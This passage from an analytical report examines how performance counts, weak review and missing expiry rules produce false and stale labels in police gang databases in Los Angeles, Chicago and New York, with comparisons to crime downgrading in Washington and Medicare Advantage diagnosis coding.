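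The strongest point in LAPD's favor is that pressure alone cannot fully explain the false cards. Metro had about 200 crime suppression officers in 2019, and investigators implicated 31 people, most of whom prosecutors thought had only been present. The other officers presumably worked under similar expectations. Some may have written false cards that nobody checked, but probably not all of them did.

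Metro officers were completing cards in more than 70 percent of stops by autumn 2019. In October, Moore told the division to rely less on vehicle stops and concentrate on finding people wanted for violent crimes, and the rate quickly fell below 40 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times. This shows that the number of cards depended heavily on what commanders asked for. But we can't isolate the effect of counting cards, because the officers were now making different kinds of stops and some of their colleagues were under investigation.

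### When a false entry pays

A simple model helps explain how a count could affect labels. Let *b* be the extra credit an officer gets for a gang card over an ordinary one, *F* the penalty for a false card, and *p* the chance that someone detects it and imposes the penalty. The expected penalty is *pF*, so a false card pays when

*b* > *pF*.

Suppose the credit for a false card is worth one day's pay and the penalty is dismissal, which costs the officer 500 days' pay. The officer then gains on average only if the chance of punishment is below one in 500. In 2023, LAPD disclosed that it had suspended one officer for five days, partly for inaccurately recording someone as a gang member, NBC Los Angeles reported. If five days' pay is the most an officer can lose, the threshold rises to one in five.

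The model so far assumes that the officer knows the label is false. More often, he will be unsure. Let *q* be his own estimate of the chance that the person is a gang member, and suppose he risks the penalty only if the person is not one. The expected penalty falls to (1 − *q*)*pF*, and writing the card pays when

*q* > 1 − *b*/(*pF*).

| Credit for a gang card, as a share of *pF* | How sure the officer must be before a gang card pays |
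|---|---|
| 10% | more than 90% |
| 25% | more than 75% |
| 50% | more than 50% |
| 75% | more than 25% |
| Over 100% | any level of confidence |

An officer can therefore produce more wrong labels without lying. As the credit for a gang card grows, an officer who is unsure needs less evidence to file one. This fits what the courts heard about Braga, Garcia and Uribe, whether or not the three believed what they wrote.

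Counting gang contacts produces errors in one direction because it raises the false-label rate without giving officers a matching incentive to leave real gang members out. An officer who fails to record a real member misses out on credit, so he has no reason to do it on purpose unless he wants to save time or do someone a favour. The recap sheet had a category for interviews with gang members, but supervisors aren't known to have rewarded anyone for establishing that a suspect was not in a gang. According to Weingart, LAPD's training materials even described a denial on a sample card as a "good clue to dig more".

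Activity targets can cause officers to miss gang members by diverting the officers' effort. An officer who needs a gang card before the end of a shift may go to a corner where he can easily find people in clothes associated with gangs, while a more careful gang member elsewhere goes unnoticed. The database would then contain more false entries and omit more actual members.

If the model is right, the reliability of a label depends on whether the officer's superiors were tracking gang interviews when the officer wrote it. A card from a Metro officer in 2018 might deserve less trust than one from a detective whose superiors didn't track them. An analyst could test this only with records of who assigned each label, when and on what evidence. No one has compared error rates between units with different targets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

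### What cameras change

Body cameras raise *p* only if someone watches the video, notices that it contradicts the card, and can punish the officer. If reviewers catch one false card in 100 and punish the officer in one in ten of those cases, the chance of punishment is one in 1,000.

Metro was the last LAPD division to get cameras, around June 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of its officers had them by that March. Before officers had cameras, a dispute over what someone had said on the street would usually have been that person's word against the officer's. Video was most useful for challenging an officer's claim that someone had admitted to being in a gang.

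Video is much less useful for checking grounds other than a claimed admission. Metro officers often finished their cards at the station, using databases, social media and colleagues' opinions, and no camera recorded how they reached their conclusions. An officer who knows that someone might check his video can write "seen in a gang area" instead of "admitted". Uribe's account of recognising the driver from earlier in the day would have been very hard to disprove if he hadn't tied it to an event with a known date.

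The case against the first three officers to have their charges dismissed also shows that detection does not guarantee punishment. Investigators had video that was supposed to contradict the word "admitted," but LAPD had never defined it. Shaw had a weaker defense because no definition of "admitted" covers a person who does not exist. In September 2021, LAPD told officers not to record an opinion that someone belonged to a gang without giving the specific facts behind it. This should make it easier to punish officers for wrong cards, since a reviewer can check those facts.

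LAPD officials acknowledge in *LAPD Disbands Gang Unit Amid Bodycam Investigation* (2026) that most footage still goes unwatched. In the Metro case, the first review happened because the family received a letter and knew its claim was wrong. Police send that letter when they enter someone in CalGang, so a person who appears only on a field interview card may never learn of the card. If the person on the card was invented, there is no one to complain.

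Officers also control when the cameras start. *Review of Los Angeles Police Department's Gang Enforcement Detail Stops* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, covers 300 stops by gang officers in 2023 that involved a search. Officers failed to turn on their body cameras on time in 199 of 716 required cases, or 28 percent, and left 61 of the 541 people they detained out of the department's stop data. The inspector general's staff then checked 10,469 recordings for unreported stops and found six incidents that officers possibly should have documented. Because the staff started from recordings, they could not find stops that officers had neither filmed nor reported.

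### Campbell's law and the competition for guns

The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is now known as Campbell's law. Campbell called his evidence for it mostly anecdotal.

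One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. When superiors judged departments by this rate, detectives could raise it by offering a burglar leniency for confessing to other burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed. As with gang cards, the incentive produced false positives that helped the officers who recorded them.

Under Campbell's law, pressure on an indicator can both corrupt the indicator and distort the work it is meant to measure. Which effect matters more may depend on how easy the indicator is to fake. An officer can raise his number of gang interviews by writing a few words on a card, so pressure can corrupt the record directly. Gun seizures are harder to fake. An officer who wants to raise that count usually has to search more people, so the pressure is more likely to distort how he polices. Investigations of LAPD's gang units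 that became public in 2026 offer evidence of this second effect.

Officers in one San Fernando Valley unit told internal investigators that they were in a "gun hunting competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Ends Gang Unit After Probe Finds Widespread Misconduct* (2026). They tracked gun arrests on a whiteboard, and the officers with the most arrests posed with a wrestling-style championship belt. One officer quoted a supervisor as telling them to "bring me back a pistola". Another said he had heard a colleague gloat about being so focused on guns that he let suspected car thieves go. The investigators concluded that officers had made improper stops and switched off their cameras to hide them. Two supervisors have filed claims saying they tried to warn their superiors and became scapegoats.

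These events date from 2022 and 2023, but in May 2026 LAPD temporarily disbanded another gang unit, in South Los Angeles, while it investigated similar allegations. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General reported no evidence of a gun quota across the gang units. But some officers felt encouraged to find guns as much as to gather intelligence, which was supposed to be their main job. Colleagues recognized officers for seizing guns, and seizure counts were among the first figures sent to commanders. The inspector general's staff saw whiteboards tracking seizures at two stations. This part of the review was based on interviews with 16 current and former officers and supervisors who volunteered, so their views may not represent those of the roughly 300 officers in these units.

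The gun findings are evidence that counts and praise can change what officers do even without a quota. Neither investigation checked whether gang labels were accurate, so the findings are not direct evidence about them, but extra stops could lead to extra gang entries. In one stop that the inspector general's staff reviewed, gang officers filled out cards on three men and threatened to write tickets and take their car until the men let the officers photograph them. LAPD no longer enters people in CalGang, but its policy still allows gang units to keep books of photographs that group suspected members by gang.

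## How records that are never removed make labels stale

A correct gang label becomes wrong when the person leaves the gang and the entry stays in the database. This can happen even when police apply the criteria properly and aren't trying to meet a target. The amount of error depends mostly on how long people stay in gangs after police list them and how long police keep the entries.

### How quickly a correct list goes out of date

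Suppose that police add 1,000 people to a database every year, and that all of them are gang members on the day of entry. They stay in the gang for another two years on average, with the same chance of leaving at any time, and police delete each entry after a fixed period. Let *m* be the average remaining membership and *T* the retention period, both in years. The share of people still in the gang *t* years after entry is then e^(−*t*/*m*). Once the database is more than *T* years old, it contains equal numbers of entries of every age up to *T*. The share of listed people who are current members is therefore the average of that expression from 0 to *T*, which is

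(*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)).

The share of people on the list who are current gang members falls from 37 percent if police keep entries for five years to 10 percent if they keep them for 20.

| Retention period | Members stay 1 more year | Members stay 2 more years | Members stay 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 32% | 52% | 75% |
| 5 years | 20% | 37% | 63% |
| 10 years | 10% | 20% | 43% |
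| 20 years | 5% | 10% | 25% |

The two-year average is an assumption. OIG-NYPD reports that police and academic researchers both say gang affiliations change frequently, but this doesn't establish the average duration that the calculation requires. That average must also start from the day police add someone to the database, which may be long after he joined the gang.

If people stay in a gang for an average of two more years after being listed, current members can make up at most 10 percent of a list that keeps entries for 20 years. The average entry covers at most two years of true membership during its 20 years on the list. This limit holds even if the chance of leaving varies from person to person and some members stay for decades.

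Keeping records longer adds very few current gang members to the list. In the example, a five-year list contains 5,000 people, about 1,840 of whom are still in a gang. A 20-year list contains 20,000 people, about 2,000 of whom are still in a gang. The longer period adds 15,000 names but only about 160 current members.

StateScoop's *Chicago Police’s ‘gang database’ is disorganized and inaccurate, report finds* describes records that Chicago police had used for more than two decades.

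The example also treats "gang member" as a single label, but an entry usually names a particular gang. In 2018, the NYPD's chief of detectives told the city council that large gangs had split into many small crews. A person who moves from one crew to another is still a gang member, but his entry now names the wrong group.

### Four safeguards

Police can limit stale and mistaken entries in four ways. With automatic expiry, the software deletes an entry after a set period unless police add something new. With periodic review, an official decides whether to keep the entry. Police can also notify people that they are listed and let them appeal the listing.

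Expiry is the most dependable protection against out-of-date labels because it works even when everyone has forgotten the entry. It is a poor remedy for false labels, which can do years of harm before they expire. An appeal can correct a false entry much sooner, since the listed person knows things the police don't, but people rarely appeal a record they don't know exists.

| Safeguard | California, 2015 | Chicago, 2019 | New York, 2022 | New York, October 2025 |
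|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | After five years, restarted by any new criterion | None | None | None |
| Periodic review | Required every year, but none of four audited agencies did it | No regular process | Required every two or three years, usually late | Required every two or three years; police reported delays of at most eight days |
| Notice | Required for minors and their parents, often late or missing | None | None | Required for parents of minors, but not carried out |
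| Appeal | Minors and parents could contest an entry | None | None | None |

Many other police departments have these gaps. OIG-NYPD compared 37 departments across the country and found that 16 had published a process for reviewing and deleting entries, and only four jurisdictions allowed appeals. Among the states in the comparison, only California and Nevada required police to notify the people they listed.

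### California's five-year clock

CalGang was the only one of the three systems in which entries expired automatically, but a former member could easily restart the five-year period, for example by living on the same street as his old gang and being seen with its members. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that an officer records a new criterion against him, the chance of five years passing without one is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. About two-thirds of former members in his position would therefore stay listed for more than five years.

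Timely deletion also depended on officers entering the right date. CalGang's software based each entry's deletion date on the date of the latest criterion, and for years it accepted dates in the future. The California State Auditor found 628 people whose deletion dates were beyond the five-year limit. The software would have kept 257 of their entries for more than a century, including one until 9997 because it had a criterion dated 9992.

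The future dates were probably typing errors and affected less than half a percent of the people in CalGang, but they went uncorrected for years. The software company said it had blocked future dates in 2014, yet 115 people with such dates were still in the system in June 2016.

Sometimes the deletion program failed. Auditors checked 104 records and found 12 that should already have been deleted. The company blamed a server error that had disrupted deletions for about two months. A programming error had also kept three people in the database seven to 13 years too long.

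State guidelines required an annual review that might have caught these mistakes, but none of the four agencies that the auditors visited carried it out, and officials at three of them did not know the guidelines existed. Instead, the 11 agencies that ran CalGang's regions were each supposed to audit 30 of their own records a year, or 330 statewide. At that pace, checking all 150,000 people would take about 450 years. The auditors also found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police entered them, including 28 whom police had entered partly for admitting to being gang members.

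Gang entries had no expiry date. Administrators periodically removed gangs with fewer than three listed members, but they did not check whether larger ones were still active. The California State Auditor found one Los Angeles gang whose history file contained no evidence of a pattern of crime since 2008. Police later produced records of other arrests, so the gang may well have been active. If a gang dissolves, the labels of all the people listed under it become out of date at once. These people may also keep one another in the database by being seen together, which counts as a new criterion.

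### What happened when California required notice

Starting in January 2014, California agencies generally had to notify minors and their parents before adding a minor to a shared gang database. Los Angeles and Santa Ana could show that they had followed this rule for only 35 of the 129 minors whose records the auditors examined. Santa Ana had written to parents but never to the minors. Los Angeles sent letters about 50 minors only after adding them to the database, and could not show that it had sent the required letters for another 29.

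The letters did not explain why police thought the child was in a gang. Parents sometimes responded with character references from a school principal or a church leader, but these did not help police find mistakes in field interview cards. In the auditor's statewide survey, families contested fewer than 3 percent of the entries. That low rate is weak evidence that the rest were right, because many families had not received a proper notice and those who had did not know what to dispute.

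The rule had a larger effect on what police entered. The number of minors added to CalGang fell by 48 percent between 2013 and 2014, and in Sonoma and Santa Clara it fell to zero. Sonoma's gang sergeant cited the administrative burden. He or she also said that parents often refused to believe their children were in gangs and would attack the agency's motives. Santa Clara's gang sergeant said his agency had no notification process yet and wanted to learn from others.

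Two agencies listed no minors rather than send the required letters home, so they cannot have thought most of the entries they left out were worth much effort. Some of those entries were presumably correct, and the California State Auditor warned that avoiding the rule made CalGang less useful.

California later extended these protections to adults. By 2023, according to OIG-NYPD, police had to give people written notice with the evidence against them and instructions for contesting it. Anyone whose challenge failed could go to court. Notice can expose false entries as well as stale ones, as it did in the Metropolitan Division case.

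### Chicago's missing safeguards

Chicago police had none of the four safeguards in 2019. The department did not notify people it had designated as gang members or give them a way to appeal. It had no process for regularly reviewing or purging old designations. Officers who discovered inaccurate information had no established internal way to correct it.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021) reports that police designated 134,242 people during arrests. The youngest were nine and the oldest 75, according to the inquiry's press release, *OIG Finds That CPD Has Made Minimal Progress*. Without a purge, a child's designation at nine would still be on file when he was 30.

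Members of the department told the inspector general that gang designations often became inaccurate as soon as someone wrote them down. If they were right, even annual reviews would have left many labels out of date. They may have meant which faction a person belongs to more than whether he is in a gang at all, but Chicago's records were supposed to help police with both questions.

Chicago police promised a new system and agreed to most of the inspector general's recommendations. Two years later, the inspector general's office found minimal progress. The department had no clear timeline, no one was clearly in charge, and officers still relied on the old records. The department had drafted a rule that gave district officers more opportunities to enter people into the system, but for eight months its website showed an earlier, more restrictive draft.

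In November 2021, Chicago's city council gave the Police Board, a civilian body that handles police discipline, the power to hear appeals from people who wanted to be removed from the gang database. Police had also agreed, in a lawsuit settlement the year before, to let people ask whether they were listed. But by winter 2022, the police had not launched the replacement system, OIG-NYPD reported.

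Chicago's police oversight commission then ordered the database shut down, and police stopped using it in September 2023, according to the Illinois Policy Institute's *4,098 Chicagoans killed in gang crime in 20 years*. The inspector general's complaints about outdated and incomplete data had prompted the order. The institute, an advocacy group, argued that losing the database had probably made gang crimes harder for police to track. A department that cannot remove individual stale entries may lose the accurate ones too.

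### New York's late reviews

New York's software emailed a detective when a review was due, but the person stayed in the database until the detective acted, however long that took.

Reviews were usually late or overdue. In a sample of 494 people entered from 2018 to 2022, OIG-NYPD found that 179 were overdue for review, including 38 who had been minors when police entered them. Detectives had reviewed another 211 people, but only 18 of those reviews were on time. The average delay was 29 days for adults and 189 days for minors, although police policy called for minors to be reviewed more often.

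One detective did nearly all the work and, according to the inspector general's office, typically had 400 to 450 entries to review each day. About 16,000 people were due for review every three years, which works out to only about 20 reviews per working day, so the office's figure probably describes a backlog. If the detective had tried to clear it in eight hours, each person would have received a little over a minute.

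Some reviews did not look for evidence of current membership. Police kept several people in the database because their social media accounts were still online. They kept at least three minors because their entries were less than three years old, even though the rules called for a review after two years. In a separate sample of 19 children entered at 13 or 14, police removed only one, who had died in a shooting the year before. They kept another because they wanted to question the child as a possible witness.

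### The 2025 follow-up

In October 2023, police limited renewals to people who had a qualifying arrest or were on probation, on parole or in custody. The New York City Department of Investigation later examined 379 entries due for review between 2020 and 2024 and found that police had reviewed only 23 on time.

The table compares those entries with 3,846 others that the software had never queued for review. Police found the others in September 2025, after the inspector general's staff asked for missing forms.

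| When police reviewed the entry | Entries | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 23 | 2 | 9% |
| Up to six months late | 205 | 31 | 15% |
| More than six months late | 151 | 64 | 42% |
| Never queued until 2025 | 3,846 | 3,478 | 90% |

Police were more likely to remove people whose reviews had been delayed longer. This is consistent with labels going stale over time, but the change in the rules also contributed. Many of the longest delays fell after October 2023, when police removed 41 percent of the people they reviewed, compared with 16 percent before.

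The 90 percent figure is the best evidence that New York's database contained many labels its own police could no longer justify. It does not measure how many people had left gangs, because a current member who avoids arrest fails the renewal test and a former member on probation passes it. Someone who never belonged to a gang could pass or fail. Reviewers also did not have to document their reasons well. The renewal forms had no supporting documents attached, and the same person signed each one as both the reporting officer and the supervisor.

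Between June 2024 and October 2025, the database shrank by 5,426 people. The 3,478 removals from the forgotten group equal almost two-thirds of that drop, which means much of the improvement came from reviews police should have done earlier.

The department attributed the delays to a staff shortage and to coding errors by the company that maintains the database. One error scheduled the first review for people entered at age 16 or 17 after three years instead of two. Of 59 minors in the follow-up sample, police had reviewed one on time and were more than six months late in reviewing 48. Another coding error affected the review dates of 1,959 people.

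If a programming error had deleted gang members' records too soon, officers who searched for them would probably have complained. Officers had no such reason to notice records that had stayed too long.

Police told the inspector general in August 2025 that the longest delay was eight days. They discovered the 3,846 forgotten entries a month later. The August figure evidently covered only people the software had flagged for review, which is a good reason to be cautious about the same figure when police repeated it in October.

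### What deactivation leaves behind

When New York police "deactivate" someone, they hide the person's gang affiliation from searches but keep the name and supporting files. By contrast, Denver's police define a purge as destroying the physical file and permanently deleting the computer record. OIG-NYPD saw little use for New York's inactive records, since police need fresh evidence to relist someone, and it warned that hackers could steal the records.

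Deactivation solves the problem for an officer who searches for a name, but not necessarily for someone who exports the underlying table. If the export omits the field that marks an entry as inactive, people are still labeled as gang members in the exported data after police have stopped labeling them that way. If the export includes that field and the relevant dates, an analyst can use the old records to see how long police kept each label. Full deletion protects the person better, but it also removes this history.

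### Notice, appeal and the police response in New York

For years, New Yorkers could not find out whether they were in the database. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, submitted about 550 requests under the state's freedom of information law, and police refused about 98 percent of them. In autumn 2022, police said they would now generally tell people whether they were listed, but they declined to put this in a written policy.

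New York City police agreed to notify the parents of minors they add to the gang database. They added 80 minors between October 2023 and June 2024 and said that notifying the parents could compromise an investigation in 53 of those cases. The city's Department of Investigation found that they had not completed any notifications in the other 27 cases either.

In 2023, police also rejected proposals to let minors appeal after a year without police contact, to shorten review periods, and to review the whole database immediately. Another rejected proposal would have hidden any entry more than 60 days overdue for review. This would have worked much like automatic expiry, since a missed deadline would have removed the name from searches.

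The NYPD accepted all 13 recommendations from the follow-up on 15 January 2026 (NYPD, 2026). It agreed to have a supervisor approve each renewal, to attach supporting documents, to print the next review date on the forms and to check every quarter for overdue entries. The detective who nominates a minor will have to notify the parents, and every six months police will look for renewals based on arrests a court has since sealed.

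These changes should make reviews more reliable if police carry them out. But the department agreed in 2023 to have supervisors review renewals and to notify parents, and two years later it was doing neither. None of the 13 recommendations calls for automatic expiry, notice to adults or a right of appeal.

### Why agencies keep old entries

If police delete a gang member's entry and he then shoots someone, people will ask why they had no record of him. If they keep a former member's entry for ten years, probably no one will ask them anything. Let *q* be the chance that a listed person is still a member, *M* the cost to the agency of deleting a current member, and *S* its cost of keeping a former one. The agency gains by keeping the entry as long as

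*qM* > (1 − *q*)*S*.

In the two-year example, *q* falls to 8 percent after five years. An agency that deletes entries at that point is acting as though missing a member is about 11 times as bad for it as keeping a stale entry. Deleting them after 20 years would imply a ratio of about 22,000 to one. Few police chiefs would defend that ratio, but an agency for which *S* is close to zero never has a reason to delete anything.

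A stale entry mainly harms the person listed and others who rely on the record. From 2009 to 2018, more than a third of all searches of Chicago's gang data came from 337 outside agencies, according to Route Fifty's *Chicago’s inspector general finds the city’s gang database is riddled with errors* (2019). Federal immigration authorities made more than 32,000 searches. Chicago police could not provide a full list of the agencies with access, so they could not have warned all of them about a wrong label.

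OIG-NYPD found no evidence that being in New York's gang database had harmed anyone, but it did not take this as proof that the database was harmless. People who didn't know they were listed could hardly report what it had done to them, and police also kept gang information elsewhere, which made it hard to trace any harm to the database.

Rules that make it harder to keep entries can also lead police to use records the rules do not cover. After a federal court decision in 1994, police in Portland, Oregon, had to notify people on their gang list, hear appeals and purge entries after four years. In 2018, the city's auditor found that they had also been using a second, undisclosed list with none of these protections. Police stopped using it once it became public.

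Police have a reasonable case for keeping gang records for a long time. New York police say their database preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost when an officer retires or changes precincts. Old records may help detectives understand a feud that began years ago, and a gang's rivals may still target a man who has left it. Police also say most people in the database have serious criminal histories. In 2018, their chief of detectives testified that 90 percent had been arrested for a felony and half for robbery.

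Those arrests are evidence of past crime, but not of current gang membership. New York police often use other sources to find out who is involved in gang violence now. For Operation Ceasefire, a programme that tries to prevent shootings by people in criminal groups, they choose participants using local officers' knowledge instead of the database. Some prosecutors doubted that the database was current and told OIG-NYPD that they would verify any affiliation before relying on it.

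The police arguments therefore support keeping a dated history more than keeping an active label. A record that an officer saw a man with gang members in 2015 stays true however long police keep it, but the label "gang member" describes him now, so it needs recent evidence.

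## The same pressures in crime categories, diagnosis codes and fraud lists

Institutions also assign crime categories, diagnoses and suspicions of fraud in the course of their own work, and officials have investigated errors in all three. These labels are a useful comparison because gang membership is unusually hard to observe, so gang databases could have faults that other records don't. Washington is the most useful case because police commanders there had a reason to want fewer crimes classified as serious.

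### Crime categories in Washington

Police officers in Washington choose a category for each crime they write up, and the department publishes the counts. Since 2002 the department has used parts of CompStat, a New York system in which commanders answer for crime in their areas. A commander looks better if an officer records a serious assault as a minor one. In Los Angeles, by contrast, officers gained by recording more gang members.

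In December 2025, Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the D.C. Office of the Inspector General to examine allegations that police were downgrading crimes. Its report, *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), describes a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" between 2015 and 2025. The inspectors studied the department's controls and did not try to determine whether individual crime reports were accurate.

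The department once had a Staff Review Unit that checked whether a report's category matched the officer's account. Its examiners worked outside the patrol chain of command, could send reports back, and had the final say in disputes. The department disbanded the unit around 2013, while changing its records system, and never replaced it. Two standing orders continued to assign work to the unit for more than a decade afterward.

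District supervisors then had to catch the mistakes. Of the 107 rejected reports the inspectors reviewed, 66 had a blank or thin narrative or lacked other required information. Software could have blocked many of these before a supervisor saw them. In 13 cases the supervisor gave no reason for the rejection, so the officer may not have known what to fix.

The current records system, Mark43, also let authorised users change the category of an approved report without getting a second approval or notifying the officer who wrote it. Staff used this function legitimately to correct data for federal reporting. But no document set out who should have which permissions. The system logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs.

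Other investigators alleged that officials had downgraded crimes on purpose. The US Attorney's office in Washington reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and concluded that police had misclassified a significant number in ways that made crime look lower, according to Newsday (2026). Republicans on the House oversight committee accused the former police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing subordinates to manipulate the figures. Neither investigation found grounds to charge anyone.

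The department has not released its internal affairs investigators' 554-page report, but the news outlet NOTUS reviewed a copy and described it in *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*. The investigators accused several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. They did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, and she denies manipulating the statistics. The department proposed firing 13 officials. By late July 2026, two had left, 11 were on leave, and disciplinary proceedings were continuing.

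Politics makes these allegations harder to weigh. President Trump had used the claim of manipulated statistics to justify taking temporary control of the city's police, so federal investigators were examining a claim their own administration had already made. The internal investigation carries more weight because it went against the department's own commanders, although an interim chief under federal scrutiny also had reason to look strict. The inspector general's staff held 30 voluntary interviews, in which some people also described supervisors influencing categories to fit the trends they expected or wanted, but the inspectors did not test those accounts.

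No one has published a reliable rate of misclassification for the city. Even widespread downgrading would not mean that crime was rising. NOTUS noted that homicides, which are very hard to reclassify, have fallen every year since 2023.

Downward errors are also easy for a reviewer to miss. Suppose a city has 1,000 serious assaults and 9,000 minor ones, and police record 200 of the serious ones as minor. Every report in the serious category is correct, so a reviewer who samples only that category finds no mistakes. In the minor category, 200 of 9,200 reports are wrong, so a sample would have an error rate of only about 2 percent, even though the count of serious assaults is 20 percent too low. People wrongly listed as gang members are easier to find, since they are all in the database.

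If police never write a report, or combine several crimes into one, checking a sample of reports from every category will not reveal the error. In August 2025, a police supervisor who thought three emergency calls were about the same event told a dispatcher to log them under one number. They were three separate burglaries, and police recorded them correctly only because the dispatcher asked about it. Staff said such cases were uncommon.

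The D.C. Office of the Inspector General therefore recommended that the department compare emergency calls with the reports that follow. The department declined, arguing that call operators don't know the criminal code and that officers often change an operator's category after investigating. The inspectors agreed that a changed category doesn't prove an error, but they wanted the comparison mainly to find calls that police had left out of their reports. They are right on this point, because reviewing existing reports can't reveal a crime that police never wrote up.

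The department accepted the rest of the recommendations. It restricted editing permissions in April 2026 and expects a new review branch to be fully working by the start of 2027.

### Diagnosis codes that raise payments

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible people got it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays more for members with illnesses that cost more to treat. It adds up factors for each member's age, sex and recorded conditions to get a risk score, then multiplies the insurer's base rate by that score.

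Doctors write the diagnosis codes, and insurers collect them and send them to CMS. A wrong code for a serious illness can raise what CMS pays the insurer for the whole of the following year, while a missing code can lower it.

An acute stroke is an emergency that needs hospital treatment, so a diagnosis code for one should normally appear in hospital data. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) looked for people who had received the code at a doctor's visit in 2020 but had no matching hospital code that year. For its May 2026 report, *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million*, HHS OIG requested the medical records behind 97 of these codes and found support for none of them.

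| What HHS OIG found | People | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier stroke, but no acute stroke at the time of the visit | 68 | Once true, now out of date |
| No support for an acute stroke | 22 | Unsupported and probably false |
| Insurer could not find the record | 4 | Unsupported |
| Illegible record | 1 | Unsupported |
| Record signed by a pharmacist, whom the rules do not accept as a source | 1 | Unsupported |
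| Weakness on one side from an old stroke, coded as a new stroke | 1 | Wrong condition |

Most of these people had suffered a stroke in the past, so the right code was "history of stroke", which adds nothing to the payment. One person in the sample had been in hospital with a stroke in 2019 and still had the acute stroke label in 2020. In the last case in the table, the insurer lost money because the correct code would have paid more.

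The auditors read only the record linked to each code. Other records could support some of the diagnoses, so HHS OIG calls the overpayments "potential". Still, it would be odd for many of these people to have had an acute stroke without a hospital recording it.

The auditors deliberately chose suspicious stroke codes, so the 100 percent failure rate does not apply to stroke codes in general. They drew their sample from 240,401 of the 773,999 Medicare Advantage members with an acute stroke code in 2020. If almost all of the suspicious codes are wrong, about three in ten people with the label did not have an acute stroke that year, even if every other code is right. Insurers received $477 million for the suspicious codes, or about $2,000 a person, and the auditors estimated that $462 million of it was overpayment.

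An earlier audit, HHS OIG's *Incorrect Acute Stroke Diagnosis Codes Submitted by Traditional Medicare Providers* (2020), suggests that money did not lead doctors to write the wrong code. It covered people who received the code under traditional Medicare and then moved to Medicare Advantage. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, and the diagnosis generally doesn't change the amount. Yet the auditors found that medical records did not support 580 of the 582 codes they reviewed.

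Those codes were also suspicious, so we can't tell from the two audits whether the mistake is more common in Medicare Advantage. They do show that doctors make it when they have little or nothing to gain. Payment matters more to whether the mistake is corrected, because an insurer that deletes a wrong stroke code gives up about $2,000. Of the 63 insurers in the 2026 audit, 59 told HHS OIG that they tried to prevent wrong stroke codes, but only 25 had procedures for finding and correcting codes already submitted. Gang databases are also weak at finding and correcting errors in existing entries.

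Some wrong codes are deliberate. The Villages Health, a Florida provider, agreed to a $542 million settlement after the Justice Department said it had fabricated diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024, according to *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Separate federal audits found that two plans, run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare, had often exaggerated how ill their members were. The plans received almost $180 million too much over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

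### How large the diagnosis problem is

The most-cited national estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC projects that members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10 percent higher than they would be in traditional Medicare, because insurers record more diagnoses. CMS cuts every score by 5.9 percent to compensate, which still leaves scores about 4 percent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). MedPAC estimates the cost at $22 billion.

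This is part of the $76 billion by which MedPAC expects Medicare Advantage payments to exceed what the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Most of the rest arises because Medicare Advantage attracts people who cost less than their risk scores predict, which is unrelated to wrong diagnoses.

CMS also applies the same cut to careful and aggressive insurers. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, so CMS took too much from those plans. Eight insurers had average scores more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare. A diagnosis code from one of those eight may be less reliable than the same code from another insurer, but an analyst can account for this only if the data include the insurer's name.

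Part of MedPAC's $22 billion may come from real illnesses that insurers record and doctors in traditional Medicare leave out, since those doctors have little reason to list everything. Fraud also contributes. MedPAC acknowledges that the available data often make it impossible to separate the causes, so the figure is not a measure of false diagnoses.

CMS measures something closer to label error by comparing a sample of submitted diagnoses with medical records. For 2023, CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure* gives $21.43 billion in overpayments and $2.23 billion in underpayments. The overpayment figure is close to MedPAC's $22 billion, but neither confirms the other. MedPAC's figure leaves out wrong codes that are equally common in traditional Medicare, which CMS counts, and includes real illnesses that only insurers record, which CMS does not count.

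Missing documents account for only $0.87 billion of the overpayments. In nearly all other cases, reviewers had a record, but it did not support what the insurer had submitted. That is stronger evidence of error than a missing document, though CMS cautions in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that improper payments are not a measure of fraud.

The ratio of almost ten to one also overstates how one-sided the errors are. Until the 2020 payment year, when reviewers found an illness in the records that the insurer had never submitted, they counted it as an underpayment. CMS then stopped counting these. In the last results under the old rule, overpayments were 6.73 percent of spending and underpayments were 3.55 percent. A year later, the figures were 4.93 and 0.49 percent. Overpayments were larger under both rules, but most of the imbalance comes from what CMS decided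 to count. The gang audits may also make errors look more one-sided than they are, because the auditors sampled people in the databases and never counted the gang members whom police had missed.

Insurers dispute MedPAC's estimate. In a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, Buck (2026, *MedPAC*) cited an analysis in which CMS leaders put the extra coding at 1.5 to 2 percent, compared with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10 percent. She also argued that MedPAC's methods ignore basic differences between the two programmes and leave out most beneficiaries.

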